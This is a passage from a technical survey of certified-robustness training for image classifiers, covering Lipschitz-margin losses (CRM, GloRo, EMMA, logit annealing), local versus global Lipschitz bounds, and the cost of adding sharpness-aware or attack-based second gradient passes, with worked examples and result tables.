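R is never larger than the true minimum, and with C classes it is at most log(C − 1)/t smaller. In the earlier three-class example, the radii are 0.3 and 0.6. With t = 10, R is 0.295, and the first rival receives 95% of the push. The smoothing matters more with many classes, since with 200 classes and the same t, R could be as much as 0.53 too low, almost four times the usual test radius.

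The full loss is

loss = cross-entropy + λ · g(R),

where g decreases as R grows. The second term applies only to correctly classified inputs. Fazlyab and colleagues considered a convex g, which would push inputs near the boundary harder than the rest, but found no significant improvement and used a linear one. A linear g rewards each extra unit of radius equally, whether the input is uncertified or already far beyond ε, unless the user adds a cap.

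### The cost of CRM's tighter bound

If the bounds K_yi are loose, CRM penalizes steepness that the network does not have. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore developed a tighter global bound, LipLT. It uses the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. The usual product of spectral norms would be the same if the slope could also be −1. LipLT splits ReLU into a linear part and a remainder:

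ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

The remainder has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2. For a layer W, a ReLU and a second layer G, the bound becomes

½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖·‖W‖,

which is never larger than the usual ‖G‖·‖W‖. For the earlier pair of layers that undo each other's stretching, the usual bound is 4. Because GW leaves every input unchanged, its norm is 1 and the new bound is 2.5. The true constant is 1, so LipLT removes half of the excess.

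For deeper networks, LipLT repeats this split at every activation and needs the norm of the product of each run of consecutive layers. A network with L linear layers has L(L + 1)/2 such runs, so 10 layers need 55 norm calculations instead of 10, and 20 layers need 210 instead of 20. Fazlyab and colleagues run many of these calculations in parallel, so the elapsed time grows in proportion to L, as it does for the ordinary bound, but the number of operations still grows with L². The same result applies to the whole batch, however, and CRM needs no additional gradient pass. Fazlyab and colleagues also compute the bound for each pair of classes separately, which means 45 pairs for CIFAR-10 but 19,900 for Tiny-ImageNet. They list very deep networks and large numbers of classes as limitations.

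For networks trained with LipLT on MNIST, replacing the usual bound with LipLT's tighter one reduced the average bound for a pair of classes from 266 to 64 and raised the share of test images certified at a radius of 1.58 from barely 1% to 63.4%. This comparison does not measure how much LipLT adds to certified accuracy, because a network trained with the usual bound would have adapted to that bound.

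### CRM against GloRo

LipLT requires an activation that acts on one value at a time, so it does not cover MinMax. Fazlyab and colleagues used ReLU. Their main table compares CRM with GloRo results from Leino and colleagues' 2021 paper, which are for ReLU networks on MNIST and MinMax networks on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and radius | GloRo, ReLU | GloRo, MinMax | CRM, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
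| MNIST, 1.58 | 51.9% | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 51.0% | 58.4% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 15.6% | 22.4% | 18.0% |

CRM did better than GloRo with ReLU on all three datasets, by 2.4 to 13.2 points. It clearly beat GloRo's best networks only on CIFAR-10. Fazlyab and colleagues report beating the state of the art on MNIST by 7.5 points, but they left out GloRo's MinMax result, which was within 0.6 points of theirs. They describe their Tiny-ImageNet result as on par with the state of the art, although it is 4.4 points below GloRo's, and their clean accuracy was 24.0%, compared with GloRo's 35.5%. Their experiments show that the loss and the bound work well together on small ReLU networks, but not how much each contributes.

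CRM is still used as a baseline. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares its certified detector of adversarial inputs with CRM.

### Logit annealing

Lai and colleagues argue that a loss should not keep enlarging every margin. They criticize certificate regularization (CR), a common addition to cross-entropy for 1-Lipschitz networks that subtracts γ times the margin from the loss of every correctly classified input. This reward starts abruptly when the margin becomes positive and never weakens as the margin grows, so inputs with very large margins continue to influence each update. They also observe that CR tends to increase margins but reduce clean accuracy.

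Their logit annealing loss starts from the offset and temperature and adds one factor:

loss = −T · (1 − p_y)^β · log p_y,

where p_y is the correct class's probability after the program has subtracted ξ from its logit and divided all the logits by T. The factor comes from the focal loss, an earlier modification of cross-entropy that reduces the weight of easy examples. With β = 0 it disappears, leaving the loss with an offset and a temperature. Lai and colleagues use β = 5.

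The table gives the push on a correctly classified input in a two-class, 1-Lipschitz network, calculated from the formulas with γ = 0.5, T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5.

| Margin | Certified radius | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with CR | Offset and temperature | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
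| 3 | 2.12 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.0004 |

Logit annealing pushes an input with a margin of 0.2 harder than any of the other losses do, even though that input is already certified at 36/255. Its push falls by about 90% between margins of 1 and 2, so the annealing takes effect far beyond the usual test radius. CR still pushes strongly at a margin of 3. CLL's push also fades far beyond the usual test radius when the training ε is large. With the multiclass formula and ε = 0.5, the setting for Tiny-ImageNet, it starts to fade only when the radius is close to 1.

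### The limited-capacity argument

Lai and colleagues justify annealing with a theorem about the ramp loss, which is 1 for a margin of zero or less, falls linearly and reaches 0 at a margin of τ. Let R̂ be the average ramp loss on n training inputs and P the probability that the network misclassifies a new input. With probability 1 − δ,

R̂ ≥ P − 2ℜ − 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The Rademacher complexity ℜ measures how well the available functions can fit random labels. If it is small, the network's error on new inputs closely limits how large its margins on the training set can be. A second result bounds ℜ by L/τ times the average length of an input vector, so a small Lipschitz constant L limits the complexity. Lai and colleagues conclude that the network cannot give every training input a large margin and should use its capacity on the inputs that still need it.

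The theorem supports this conclusion only loosely. It limits the average ramp loss, not any particular margin, and if P is close to zero it imposes no limit. The bound on ℜ is also too large to be useful. A uniformly mid-grey image of CIFAR-10's size has a length of about 28, so with L = τ = 1 the bound on ℜ for such images is also about 28, which puts the lower limit on R̂ far below zero.

In networks trained with cross-entropy, CR or logit annealing, no training input reached a margin above 2.0, even with a larger γ in CR. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with CR and 0.284 with annealing. CR also spread the radii more widely, with a variance of 0.100 compared with 0.080 for annealing. As the capacity argument predicts, CR enlarged some margins a great deal, while annealing helped more of the inputs in the middle.

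### How much the annealing loss contributes

Lai and colleagues introduced the loss with BRONet, a network that has new orthogonal layers. To separate the contributions, they started from LiResNet trained with EMMA on ImageNet and added one change at a time.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with EMMA | 47.3% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
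| Add logit annealing | 47.8% | 36.6% | 26.7% | 18.7% |
| Change the downsampling layer | 48.8% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| Add the orthogonal layers | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |

The annealing loss accounts for 1.3 of the 2.3 points gained at 36/255 and 1.8 of the 2.7 gained at 108/255, more than the other two changes together. Lai and colleagues combined it with EMMA, using EMMA to adjust the rival logits and annealing to weight the result. The gain therefore shows that annealing improves a network trained with EMMA, but not that it would do better alone.

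Annealing helped less on easier data. With generated training images, adding it to LiResNet left certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 unchanged at 78.1% for a radius of 36/255 and raised it from 53.1% to 54.2% for 108/255. Without generated images, annealing lowered the smaller BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that results at large radii are less consistent.

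None of these experiments isolates the annealing factor. Replacing plain cross-entropy with the full loss in a small orthogonal network raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet, but that loss also adds the offset and the temperature. Lai and colleagues tested β = 1, 3, 5 and 7 on CIFAR-100, but not β = 0. As β increased, certified accuracy stayed between 35.5% and 35.7% at 36/255 and fell steadily from 17.2% to 16.1% at 108/255. The offset and temperature may therefore account for much of the gain, as they seem to in CLL's results on 1-Lipschitz networks.

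### Which results are comparable

CLL and CRM were both tested on CIFAR-10 with the same eight-layer layout, although the activations and bounds differed. CRM certified 64.2% of the images at 36/255 and CLL 61.3%, but CRM's clean accuracy was 2.8 points lower. Raising the slack in CLL also raises certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, so part of CRM's lead may reflect a different balance between the two. On the ten-layer Tiny-ImageNet network, CLL reached 25.9% certified and 39.8% clean accuracy, compared with 18.0% and 24.0% for CRM. CRM needed a small change to that network's padding.

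The papers that introduced these two losses did not compare them with EMMA in controlled experiments, and Lai and colleagues did not test annealing against the original GloRo loss. Published scores cannot replace these comparisons because the networks differ too much. On CIFAR-10, LiResNet certified about five points more than the small CLL network, whether LiResNet was trained with EMMA or with GloRo-TRADES. A fair test would train LiResNet with each loss and tune each one equally thoroughly, since CLL, CRM and annealing each have at least two settings that GloRo lacks.

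## Local Lipschitz bounds: a separate calculation for every input

The losses described so far all rely on a global Lipschitz bound, but a certificate for one image x only needs a bound that holds inside the ball of radius ε around x. The local Lipschitz constant at x is the steepest slope between any two points in that ball. It is never larger than the global constant, so local bounds should certify more images. Researchers disagree about whether the gain is worth a separate calculation for every image.

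### The case for local bounds

Suppose a two-class network takes one number as input and classifies it by the sign of its output f. Let f(0) = 0, and let f have slope 1 between −5 and 5 and slope 10 everywhere else. At x = 1 the margin is 1. For perturbations of up to ε = 0.5, the local constant is 1, so the margin can fall by at most 0.5 and the certificate holds. The global constant is 10, which allows a fall of 5, so the global certificate fails. That constant comes from a steep region that no perturbation within ε of x can reach.

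In ordinary networks, local bounds can be far smaller than global ones. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified local bounds for networks that are already trained. In one test, the product of the layers' norms was about 31 billion. The local bounds dropped sharply as the region around the input shrank, and approached the network's slope at the region's centre, which is the lowest value a valid bound can take. For large regions, the local bound stays close to the global constant.

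Calculating the local constant exactly is NP-complete, as *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, exact solvers work only for small networks, and a faster method that samples slopes near the input gives an estimate but no certificate. Training needs a bound that is valid, quick to compute and differentiable with respect to the weights.

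### Theorem 3: a global bound can certify the same points

In the example above, the function f(x) = x has the same decision boundary as the original and a global constant of 1, so it certifies x = 1 without any local calculation. Theorem 3 of Leino and colleagues, the construction mentioned earlier, provides such a replacement for any finite set of points. Let f be a classifier with two classes, whose sign gives the prediction. Let K_L(x, ε) be its local constant at x, and let S be a finite set of points that the local constants certify, so that

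|f(x)| > ε·K_L(x, ε) for every x in S.

Then there is another classifier g, with global constant K_G, that makes the same predictions on S and satisfies

|g(x)| > ε·K_G for every x in S.

The proof begins with a lemma that two points are more than 2ε apart if a classifier is locally robust with radius ε at both and gives them different classes. The lemma follows from the same midpoint argument as for global robustness.

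Leino and colleagues then build g from a Voronoi tessellation, which divides the input space into one cell for each point of S. A cell contains everything that is closer to its own point than to any other. Some walls between cells separate points that f puts in different classes, and these walls together form the boundary B of the new classifier. If d(x) is the distance from x to B, then

g(x) = ± d(x)/ε,

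with the sign that f gives to the point whose cell contains x. The rest of the proof checks the slope and the margins.

1. Moving an input by some distance changes its distance to B by at most that much. If the move crosses B, the distances on the two sides add up to at most the length of the move. The slope of g is therefore at most 1/ε everywhere, and ε·K_G is at most 1.
2. Any point on B is equally far from two points of S with different classes. By the lemma those two are more than 2ε apart, so each is more than ε from the point on B, and all other points of S are at least as far away. Every point of S thus has d(x) > ε and |g(x)| > 1, which is enough for the global certificate.

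For instance, let S contain −1 and 4 in the negative class and 1 in the positive class, with ε = 0.5. The decision boundaries lie halfway between neighbours, at 0 and 2.5. The points −1, 4 and 1 are at distances 1, 1.5 and 1 from the nearest boundary, so g takes the values −2, −3 and 2 there. The slope of g has magnitude 2, so g can change by at most 1 within a ball of radius 0.5. This is too little to change its sign at any of the three points, so they all pass.

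With more than two classes, g has one output per class. The output for the class of the nearest point in S is d(x)/ε, and the others are zero.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that a suitable function exists. This refutes the claim that a global bound must certify fewer points than a local one, but it does not guarantee that training can find the function or that a network of a given size can represent it.

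The theorem also uses the true global Lipschitz constant of g. The product of the layers' norms is a looser bound, so even a network that represented g perfectly might fail to certify the points with it.

The theorem also covers only a finite set S, whose points must be known to construct g. On any other input, g classifies by the nearest point in S, which usually works badly on photographs. When S is a training set, the theorem therefore guarantees perfect certificates on the training images but nothing about accuracy on new ones.

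### Corners in piecewise-linear networks

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023), by one of GloRo's creators, revisits which functions a network can represent. It first proves a stronger version of the theorem. Given any classifier with a Lipschitz network function, let the output for its predicted class be the distance to the decision boundary and let the other outputs be zero. The new function makes the same predictions everywhere, and every margin has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A global certificate then succeeds at exactly those inputs that lie at least ε from the boundary, so it misses no robust input.

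Networks with ReLU or MinMax activations usually cannot represent this function. They are piecewise linear, meaning they are linear within each of the regions that divide the input space. Their level curves, along which the margin is constant, therefore consist of straight pieces. The inputs that a global bound can barely certify lie on the level curve where the margin equals εK. But the inputs at distance exactly ε from a boundary with a corner lie partly on a circular arc.

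A network with two inputs and the margin max(x₁, x₂) predicts one class when both inputs are negative and the other when either is positive, so its decision boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. The Lipschitz constant is 1, so certification at ε = 0.5 requires a margin above 0.5. At (0.4, 0.4) the margin is only 0.4, and the certificate fails. But the prediction is robust, because the nearest point of the boundary is the corner, 0.57 away. A local Lipschitz constant doesn't help here, because the slope inside the ball is also 1.

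The share of inputs lost in this way grows quickly with dimension. Leino considers a corner where d perpendicular boundaries meet. The network certifies nothing in a cube of width ε opposite the corner, but only the part of the cube within ε of the corner is not robust. That part is 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 52% in three and about 0.25% in ten, so in ten dimensions nearly every input in the cube is robust. The farthest lies √10·ε, or about 3.2ε, from the boundary. This thought experiment does not measure how often real images lie opposite such corners.

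Leino also proves that exact local constants cannot remove the problem for piecewise-linear networks in general. If the local constant is the same at every input exactly ε from the boundary, it certifies no more than a single constant would. If it differs between these inputs, it must jump, because a piecewise-linear network has only finitely many slopes, while the margin varies continuously. Just on the side of the jump where the constant is larger, the margin is therefore too small to certify the input, even though the input is robust.

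### Rounding the corner with more neurons

A piecewise-linear network can approximate a curve with many short straight pieces. In the two-input example, changing the margin to max(x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/√2) keeps the boundary and the true Lipschitz constant but cuts off the corner of the level curve. The margin at (0.4, 0.4) rises to 0.57, which is enough to certify the point. But the obvious way to build this function starts with a layer that computes the three terms, and that layer has spectral norm √2. With K = √2, certification requires a margin of 0.71, so the point fails again. The extra pieces help only if they don't loosen the computed bound.

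Leino tested how many neurons training needs for this. The data consisted of two classes placed around the same right-angled boundary, with the second class following the arc at distance ε, so perfect certified accuracy was possible. A hand-built MinMax network with two hidden neurons reproduces the boundary exactly, and the product of its norms gives the true constant of 1, yet it cannot certify all the points near the arc. Leino then trained networks with one hidden layer using GloRo-TRADES:

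- With 2 hidden neurons, the network did not reach the accuracy of the hand-built one.
- With 20, it certified more points than the hand-built network, but its level curves were still too angular to follow the data.
- With 200, its level curves were nearly smooth, and it certified almost all the points.

Leino concludes that the network needed 100 times as many neurons as the boundary alone requires. The experiment included no sizes between 20 and 200, so it shows only that the number needed with this training method lies somewhere in that range.

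The smaller networks also made the corner too blunt, which leaves fewer robust points uncertified but worsens the boundary. Loose certificates can therefore result in low clean accuracy. Adding neurons may not solve the problem on new images, because training rounds the level curves only near corners that affect training images. For future work, Leino suggests smooth activations that, like MinMax, preserve the size of small changes.

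### Removing neurons that cannot change

Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue for local rather than global bounds in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021). They keep the layer-by-layer product but calculate it separately for each image, leaving out neurons whose outputs cannot change within the ball around that image.

The method first finds a lower and an upper limit for the input to every neuron, in the same way as the earlier method BCP. It calculates these limits in two ways and keeps the tighter limits for each neuron. Suppose a neuron has two weights, 3 and −4. If each value entering the neuron can move by at most 0.1, their weighted sum can move by at most 0.7. If the two values together can move by a distance of at most 0.1, the sum can move by at most 0.5, because the weight vector has length 5.

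A ReLU whose input stays below zero always outputs zero, so no perturbation in the ball passes through it. The program can delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the product of the reduced norms is never larger than the global bound. For a network with three weight matrices, it is

K(x) = ‖W₃D₂‖ · ‖D₂W₂D₁‖ · ‖D₁W₁‖,

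where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that can change and a 0 for each that can't.

A ReLU that is always positive still passes every change on, so its row and column stay in the weight matrices. Huang and colleagues considered merging the matrices on either side of such neurons, but the resulting sum of terms could exceed the global bound.

To create more constant neurons, they clip ReLU at an upper threshold θ, which training adjusts for each neuron. A neuron's output is then constant if its input stays below zero or above θ. They clip MinMax in a similar way, with a ceiling for the larger value of each pair and a floor for the smaller. An optional penalty pushes neurons towards their constant regions. The penalty raised certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 19.9% to 20.7%, but making it ten times as strong lowered accuracy to 19.8%. The settings for MNIST and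 CIFAR-10 don't include the penalty.

### The saving on a small matrix

Huang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network of three inputs and one output. Its first two weight matrices are both diagonal, with entries 3, 2 and 1, and its last is the row (1, 1, 1). θ is 1 for every neuron. The matrices' norms are 3, 3 and √3, so the global bound is 9√3, or about 15.6.

For the input (1, −1, 0) and ε = 0.1, the first layer gives these limits:

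| Neuron | Limits before activation | Output after clipped ReLU | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1 | No |
| 2 | −2.2 to −1.8 | 0 | No |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | Yes |

The second layer outputs 3, 0 and a value between 0 and 0.1, so again only the third neuron can change. Each matrix shrinks to the single entry 1, so the local bound is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A perturbation of 0.1 can therefore change the output by at most 0.1, whereas the global bound allows a change of up to 1.56.

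Almost all of this reduction comes from the clipping. With ordinary ReLU, only the second neuron would be constant, so the reduced norms would be 3, 3 and √2, and the bound would be about 12.7. Which neurons are constant matters more than how many, because removing a row lowers the norm only if that row contributes to the direction the layer stretches most. In a trained CIFAR-10 network, the method left more neurons free to change than BCP did but still had a tighter local bound.

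### Power iteration for every image

The reduced matrices differ from image to image, so the program has to run power iteration separately for each image. For an eight-layer network and a batch of 256 images, two rounds of power iteration take 16 layer calculations with a global bound and 4,096 with local bounds.

Running two rounds for every image adds about as much work as two gradient passes over the batch, so an update takes about three passes instead of one, plus the work of finding the neurons' limits. Doubling the batch size doubles both the ordinary work and the local calculations, so their ratio stays the same. The global bound takes the same work for any batch size, so doubling the batch halves its work relative to the ordinary work.

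Two rounds are enough only if each calculation starts close to the right direction. A global method stores one vector per layer between updates. The local method needs one per layer for every training image, and the program has to find it again when the image returns in the next epoch. Huang and colleagues compared this with starting from random vectors, using an eight-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10:

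| Starting vectors | Rounds | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 76.7% | 0.5% |
| Random | 5 | 73.7% | 46.0% |
| Random | 10 | 72.0% | 51.6% |
| Stored | 2 | 70.7% | 54.3% |

With two rounds from a random start, the estimated norms were too low during training, so the loss did not stop the network from becoming steep. Certification uses converged norms, so almost every certificate failed. Ten rounds fix most of this problem but require about eleven gradient passes per update, the same number as ten-step adversarial training.

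Storing the vectors takes a lot of memory. The paper gives no total in bytes, but the layer sizes imply about 114,000 numbers per CIFAR-10 image. With 32-bit numbers, that is about 23 GB for the 50,000 training images, whereas the global method's vectors take less than half a megabyte. The same calculation gives about 370 GB for the larger Tiny-ImageNet network and its 100,000 training images. Huang and colleagues suggest compressing the vectors, and point out that low precision would be enough because they are only starting points. Memory use during the training step also grows with batch size, because every image has its own limits, reduced matrices and power iteration vectors.

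### What the local bound gained

The table shows certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. The radius is 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for the other datasets. BCP uses global norms to calculate its ball.

| Dataset and activation | Baseline | With the local bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | GloRo: 50.1 (92.9) | 55.8 (96.3) |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | GloRo: 49.3 (70.7) | 51.3 (76.4) |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | BCP: 51.3 (65.7) | 54.3 (70.7) |
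| CIFAR-10, MinMax | GloRo: 58.4 (77.0) | 60.7 (77.4) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ReLU | BCP: 20.0 (28.7) | 20.7 (30.8) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MinMax | GloRo: 22.4 (35.5) | 23.4 (36.9) |

In the ReLU rows for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the local bound improved both accuracies by at least two points. The gain in certified accuracy over GloRo shrinks to 3.9 points on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10 when compared with the stronger ReLU results in Leino and colleagues' paper. In the MinMax rows, the networks with local bounds used BCP's loss and the baselines used GloRo's, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the bound.

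A 2023 table by Hu and colleagues lists 60.7% for the local method on CIFAR-10 and an updated 60.0% for GloRo. On Tiny-ImageNet, it repeats the earlier figures of 23.4% for the local method and 22.4% for GloRo. The main results of Huang and colleagues are the best of three runs. Their eight-layer ReLU network averaged 53.96% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 0.60, so a lead of 0.7 points could be partly luck. All of these are older results on small networks.

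Most of the benefit came from training with the local bound. When Huang and colleagues applied it to a network already trained with BCP, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. A network trained with the local bound reached 54.3%. On this second network, a global bound could certify 51.0% of the test images, so the local calculation at test time added 3.3 points.

The reduced matrices captured little of the possible gap between local and global constants. The network's average local bound was 6.68, 15% below its global bound of 7.89. On GloRo's CIFAR-10 network, the average local slope that Leino and colleagues found by search was 77% below the global bound. The two networks differ, and a search can miss steep places, but the comparison suggests much tighter local bounds may be possible.

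### What it cost

Huang and colleagues report these training times in seconds per epoch:

| Dataset | GloRo | BCP | Local bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.0 | 17.3 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10, eight layers | 6.5 | 26.0 | 69.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | not reported | 343.5 | 398.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the local method took almost 11 times as long per epoch as GloRo, or about 15.5 hours over 800 epochs compared with 1.4. BCP calculates the neurons' limits without running power iteration for each image, so the difference between its 26.0 seconds per epoch and the local method's 69.8 is roughly the time added by the separate power iterations. The smaller increase on Tiny-ImageNet fits this explanation, because the ReLU network there used one round of power iteration per update instead of two.

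Certification also becomes slower. Power iteration for one layer of the CIFAR-10 network took 137 rounds on average to converge. Huang and colleagues avoid most of these calculations by skipping the images that the global bound already certifies (51.0%) and those the network gets wrong with or without an attack (35.2%), which leaves 13.8%. The saving would be smaller in actual use, where there are no labels to identify wrong predictions. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, certifying the whole test set took seven minutes. GloRo took 0.4 seconds in Leino and colleagues' test, on different hardware.

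Using the extra computation for a larger network with a global bound later proved more effective. Hu and colleagues trained a small LiResNet, with six blocks and 5 million weights, that certified 64.4% of the CIFAR-10 images and 29.0% of the Tiny-ImageNet images. The networks with local bounds had 2 million weights and certified 60.7% and 23.4%. Widening an ordinary convolutional network and training it with GloRo-TRADES gave 26.6% on Tiny-ImageNet but only 58.8% on CIFAR-10, so extra width does not explain the whole improvement. Hu and colleagues did not train a network with local bounds on ImageNet, because they judged that the calculation would take too much time and memory.

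## Adding a second gradient pass to certified training

Local bounds use extra computation to find a smaller K for each image. Another option is to keep the global bound and use a second gradient pass to choose a better weight update. The first pass finds a small change that raises the loss, either to the weights, as in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), or to the images, as in attack-based training. The second pass computes the gradient with that change applied.

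There appears to be no published controlled test of GloRo, EMMA or another Lipschitz-margin loss with either kind of second pass. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) compared Lipschitz networks with adversarially trained ones on MNIST, but did not train the Lipschitz networks on adversarial examples. The effect of a second pass on these losses therefore has to be inferred from their formulas and from experiments on other kinds of training.

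### Moving the weights

Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2020 to make networks more accurate on new data. It rests on the observation that networks often generalize better when their training loss stays low under small changes to the weights. If w stands for all the weights and L for the training loss, SAM looks for the w that minimizes

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v).

Finding this maximum exactly would take too long, so each update approximates it in four steps:

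1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at w.
2. Move the weights uphill to ŵ = w + ρ·g/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient ĝ at ŵ, using the same batch.
4. Go back to w and update it to w − η·ĝ, where η is the learning rate.

SAM computes the gradient ĝ at one point and applies it at another. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, plotted the loss around the weights during training and found that ĝ usually points closer to the highest nearby loss than g does, so a step against ĝ moves away from that region more directly. They also found that ĝ can approximate the direction toward that region less well when SAM takes several uphill steps, so more passes don't necessarily give a better update.

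Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, expand the loss at the moved weights:

L(ŵ) ≈ L(w) + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²c,

where c is the curvature of the loss along g. For most of training the middle term outweighs the last, so SAM mainly penalizes large gradients. Curvature, which is what defines a flat minimum, becomes comparable only late in training, when the gradients are small.

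### Moving the input

Attack-based training perturbs each image x rather than the weights w. Like the adversarial training described earlier, it moves x to a nearby x′ with higher loss, then computes the gradient with respect to w at x′.

The global Lipschitz bound K depends only on the weights, so an attack changes only the logits, and the program can reuse the same K throughout the search. SAM changes the weights from w to ŵ, so K(ŵ) generally differs from K(w), and the program has to run power iteration again at ŵ. If it reused the old K as a constant, the second gradient would no longer work to lower the bound.

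The two-class linear model from the first section shows the difference. Its margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, and at x = (1, 1) both the margin and K are 5. With 3, 4 and −2 as the weights and ε = 0.5, the table shows the effect of moving either the weights or the input a distance of 0.5 in the direction that increases the GloRo loss.

| | Margin | K | Certified radius | GloRo loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
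| Original | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Weights moved (SAM) | 4.15 | 4.66 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Input moved (attack) | 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

SAM's uphill step lowered K here, because shrinking the weights reduced the margin by more than it reduced the bound. With the old K of 5, the program would have calculated a radius of 0.83 instead of 0.89. In other networks the step may raise K. A network with eight fully connected layers, each with a spectral norm of 1.4, has a K of about 15. With ρ = 0.05, a common setting for SAM, the step could raise that K by up to 11%. The increase can be larger for convolutions, which use each weight at many positions.

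### Complications for GloRo and EMMA

The attack row of the table also shows a problem with applying the GloRo loss at x′. The original image has a certified radius of 1, twice what the loss requires, yet at x′ the predicted class only ties with ⊥. Applying the loss at x′ requires a certified radius of ε around a point already ε away from x, which in the worst case means a radius of 2ε around x.

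One solution is to divide the radius between the attack and the certificate, but this makes the requirement too weak. The attack would search within (1 − τ)ε of x, for some τ between 0 and 1, and the loss would require a certificate of radius τε at x′. The margin at x′ is at least m(x) − (1 − τ)εK, so if x has a certificate of radius ε, x′ has one of radius τε. The reverse may be false, so training could accept images that the final certificate rejects.

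Another solution is to use ordinary cross-entropy at x′ and keep the GloRo loss at x. But Lipschitz-margin training already computes cross-entropy at x with every margin reduced by the most that the Lipschitz bound allows, so its loss is never lower than ordinary cross-entropy at x′. The attack can therefore only help estimate how far the true worst-case loss is below this upper bound. That estimate might keep the loss from penalizing images that are robust but uncertified, but it can't certify them.

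Combining SAM with EMMA creates a problem specific to EMMA. When the true class outscores a rival but the network cannot yet certify against that rival, the clipped radius makes the rival's term in the loss exactly 1. If the program recalculates the clipped radius at ŵ, the term is usually still 1, so moving the weights does not raise this part of the loss. The gradient still pushes towards a larger radius, but the update can no longer be described as reducing the highest nearby loss, which is SAM's aim. Keeping the clipped radius from the first pass would avoid this. With K = 2, for example, a weight change that reduced the radius from 0.30 to 0.27 would then raise the term from 1 to about 1.06.

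### The cost in gradient passes

The table applies these methods to Leino and colleagues' 2021 CIFAR-10 run, whose 800 epochs at 6.9 seconds took about 1.5 hours.

| Training step | Gradient passes per update | Bound calculations per update | Estimated time for the 2021 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GloRo or EMMA | 1 | 1 | 1.5 hours |
| SAM | 2 | 2 | 3.1 hours |
| SAM on half of the updates | 1.5 on average | 1.5 on average | 2.3 hours |
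| SAM with k uphill steps | k + 1 | k + 1 | 1.5 × (k + 1) hours |
| Attack with one step | 2 | 1 | up to 3.1 hours |
| Attack with ten steps | 11 | 1 | up to 17 hours |
| Attack with k steps | k + 1 | 1 | up to 1.5 × (k + 1) hours |

These estimates assume the same hardware, batch size and number of epochs, and a running time proportional to the number of passes. The attack figures are upper estimates because the program calculates the bound only once. In the ReLU version of this network, calculating the bound seems to have taken almost half of each epoch. If the same share applied here, a one-step attack would take about 2.4 hours and a ten-step attack about 10 hours. A loss with separate terms at x and x′ needs up to one more pass than the table shows.

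### Measured costs of SAM and a single-pass substitute

Most recent work on SAM concerns ordinary classifiers, so it reports clean accuracy. Chen and Zhou report that 200 epochs of SAM on CIFAR-10 took 2.35 hours for a ResNet-18 and 8.02 hours for a DenseNet-121. Their own version, which tests several directions to find the highest nearby loss, added 0.2% to 5% to SAM's time. It makes better use of the second pass but still needs it. Wang and colleagues' method, which adjusts ρ to the size of the gradient at every step, also needs two passes.

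*EMASAM* (Ratchatorn and Tanaka, 2026) removes the second gradient pass. It keeps a running average of the weights, which moves 1% of the way towards the current weights after each update. To choose a direction, the method uses the difference between the current and averaged weights instead of a gradient. It moves a fixed distance from the average in this direction, computes one gradient there and uses it to update the current weights. The averaged weights are the final model.

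The table shows some of their clean accuracies. The third row of results uses the averaged weights without any move.

| Method | Passes | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 94.6% | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| SAM | 2 | 96.1% | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| Weight averaging alone | 1 | 96.0% | 79.3% | 76.5% |
| EMASAM | 1 | 96.2% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

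EMASAM matched or slightly beat SAM in these three settings, although SAM was 1.1 points better with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. Averaging alone gave almost all of SAM's gain on CIFAR-10 and about three-quarters of it on CIFAR-100, so any test of SAM on a certified network should also test averaging alone.

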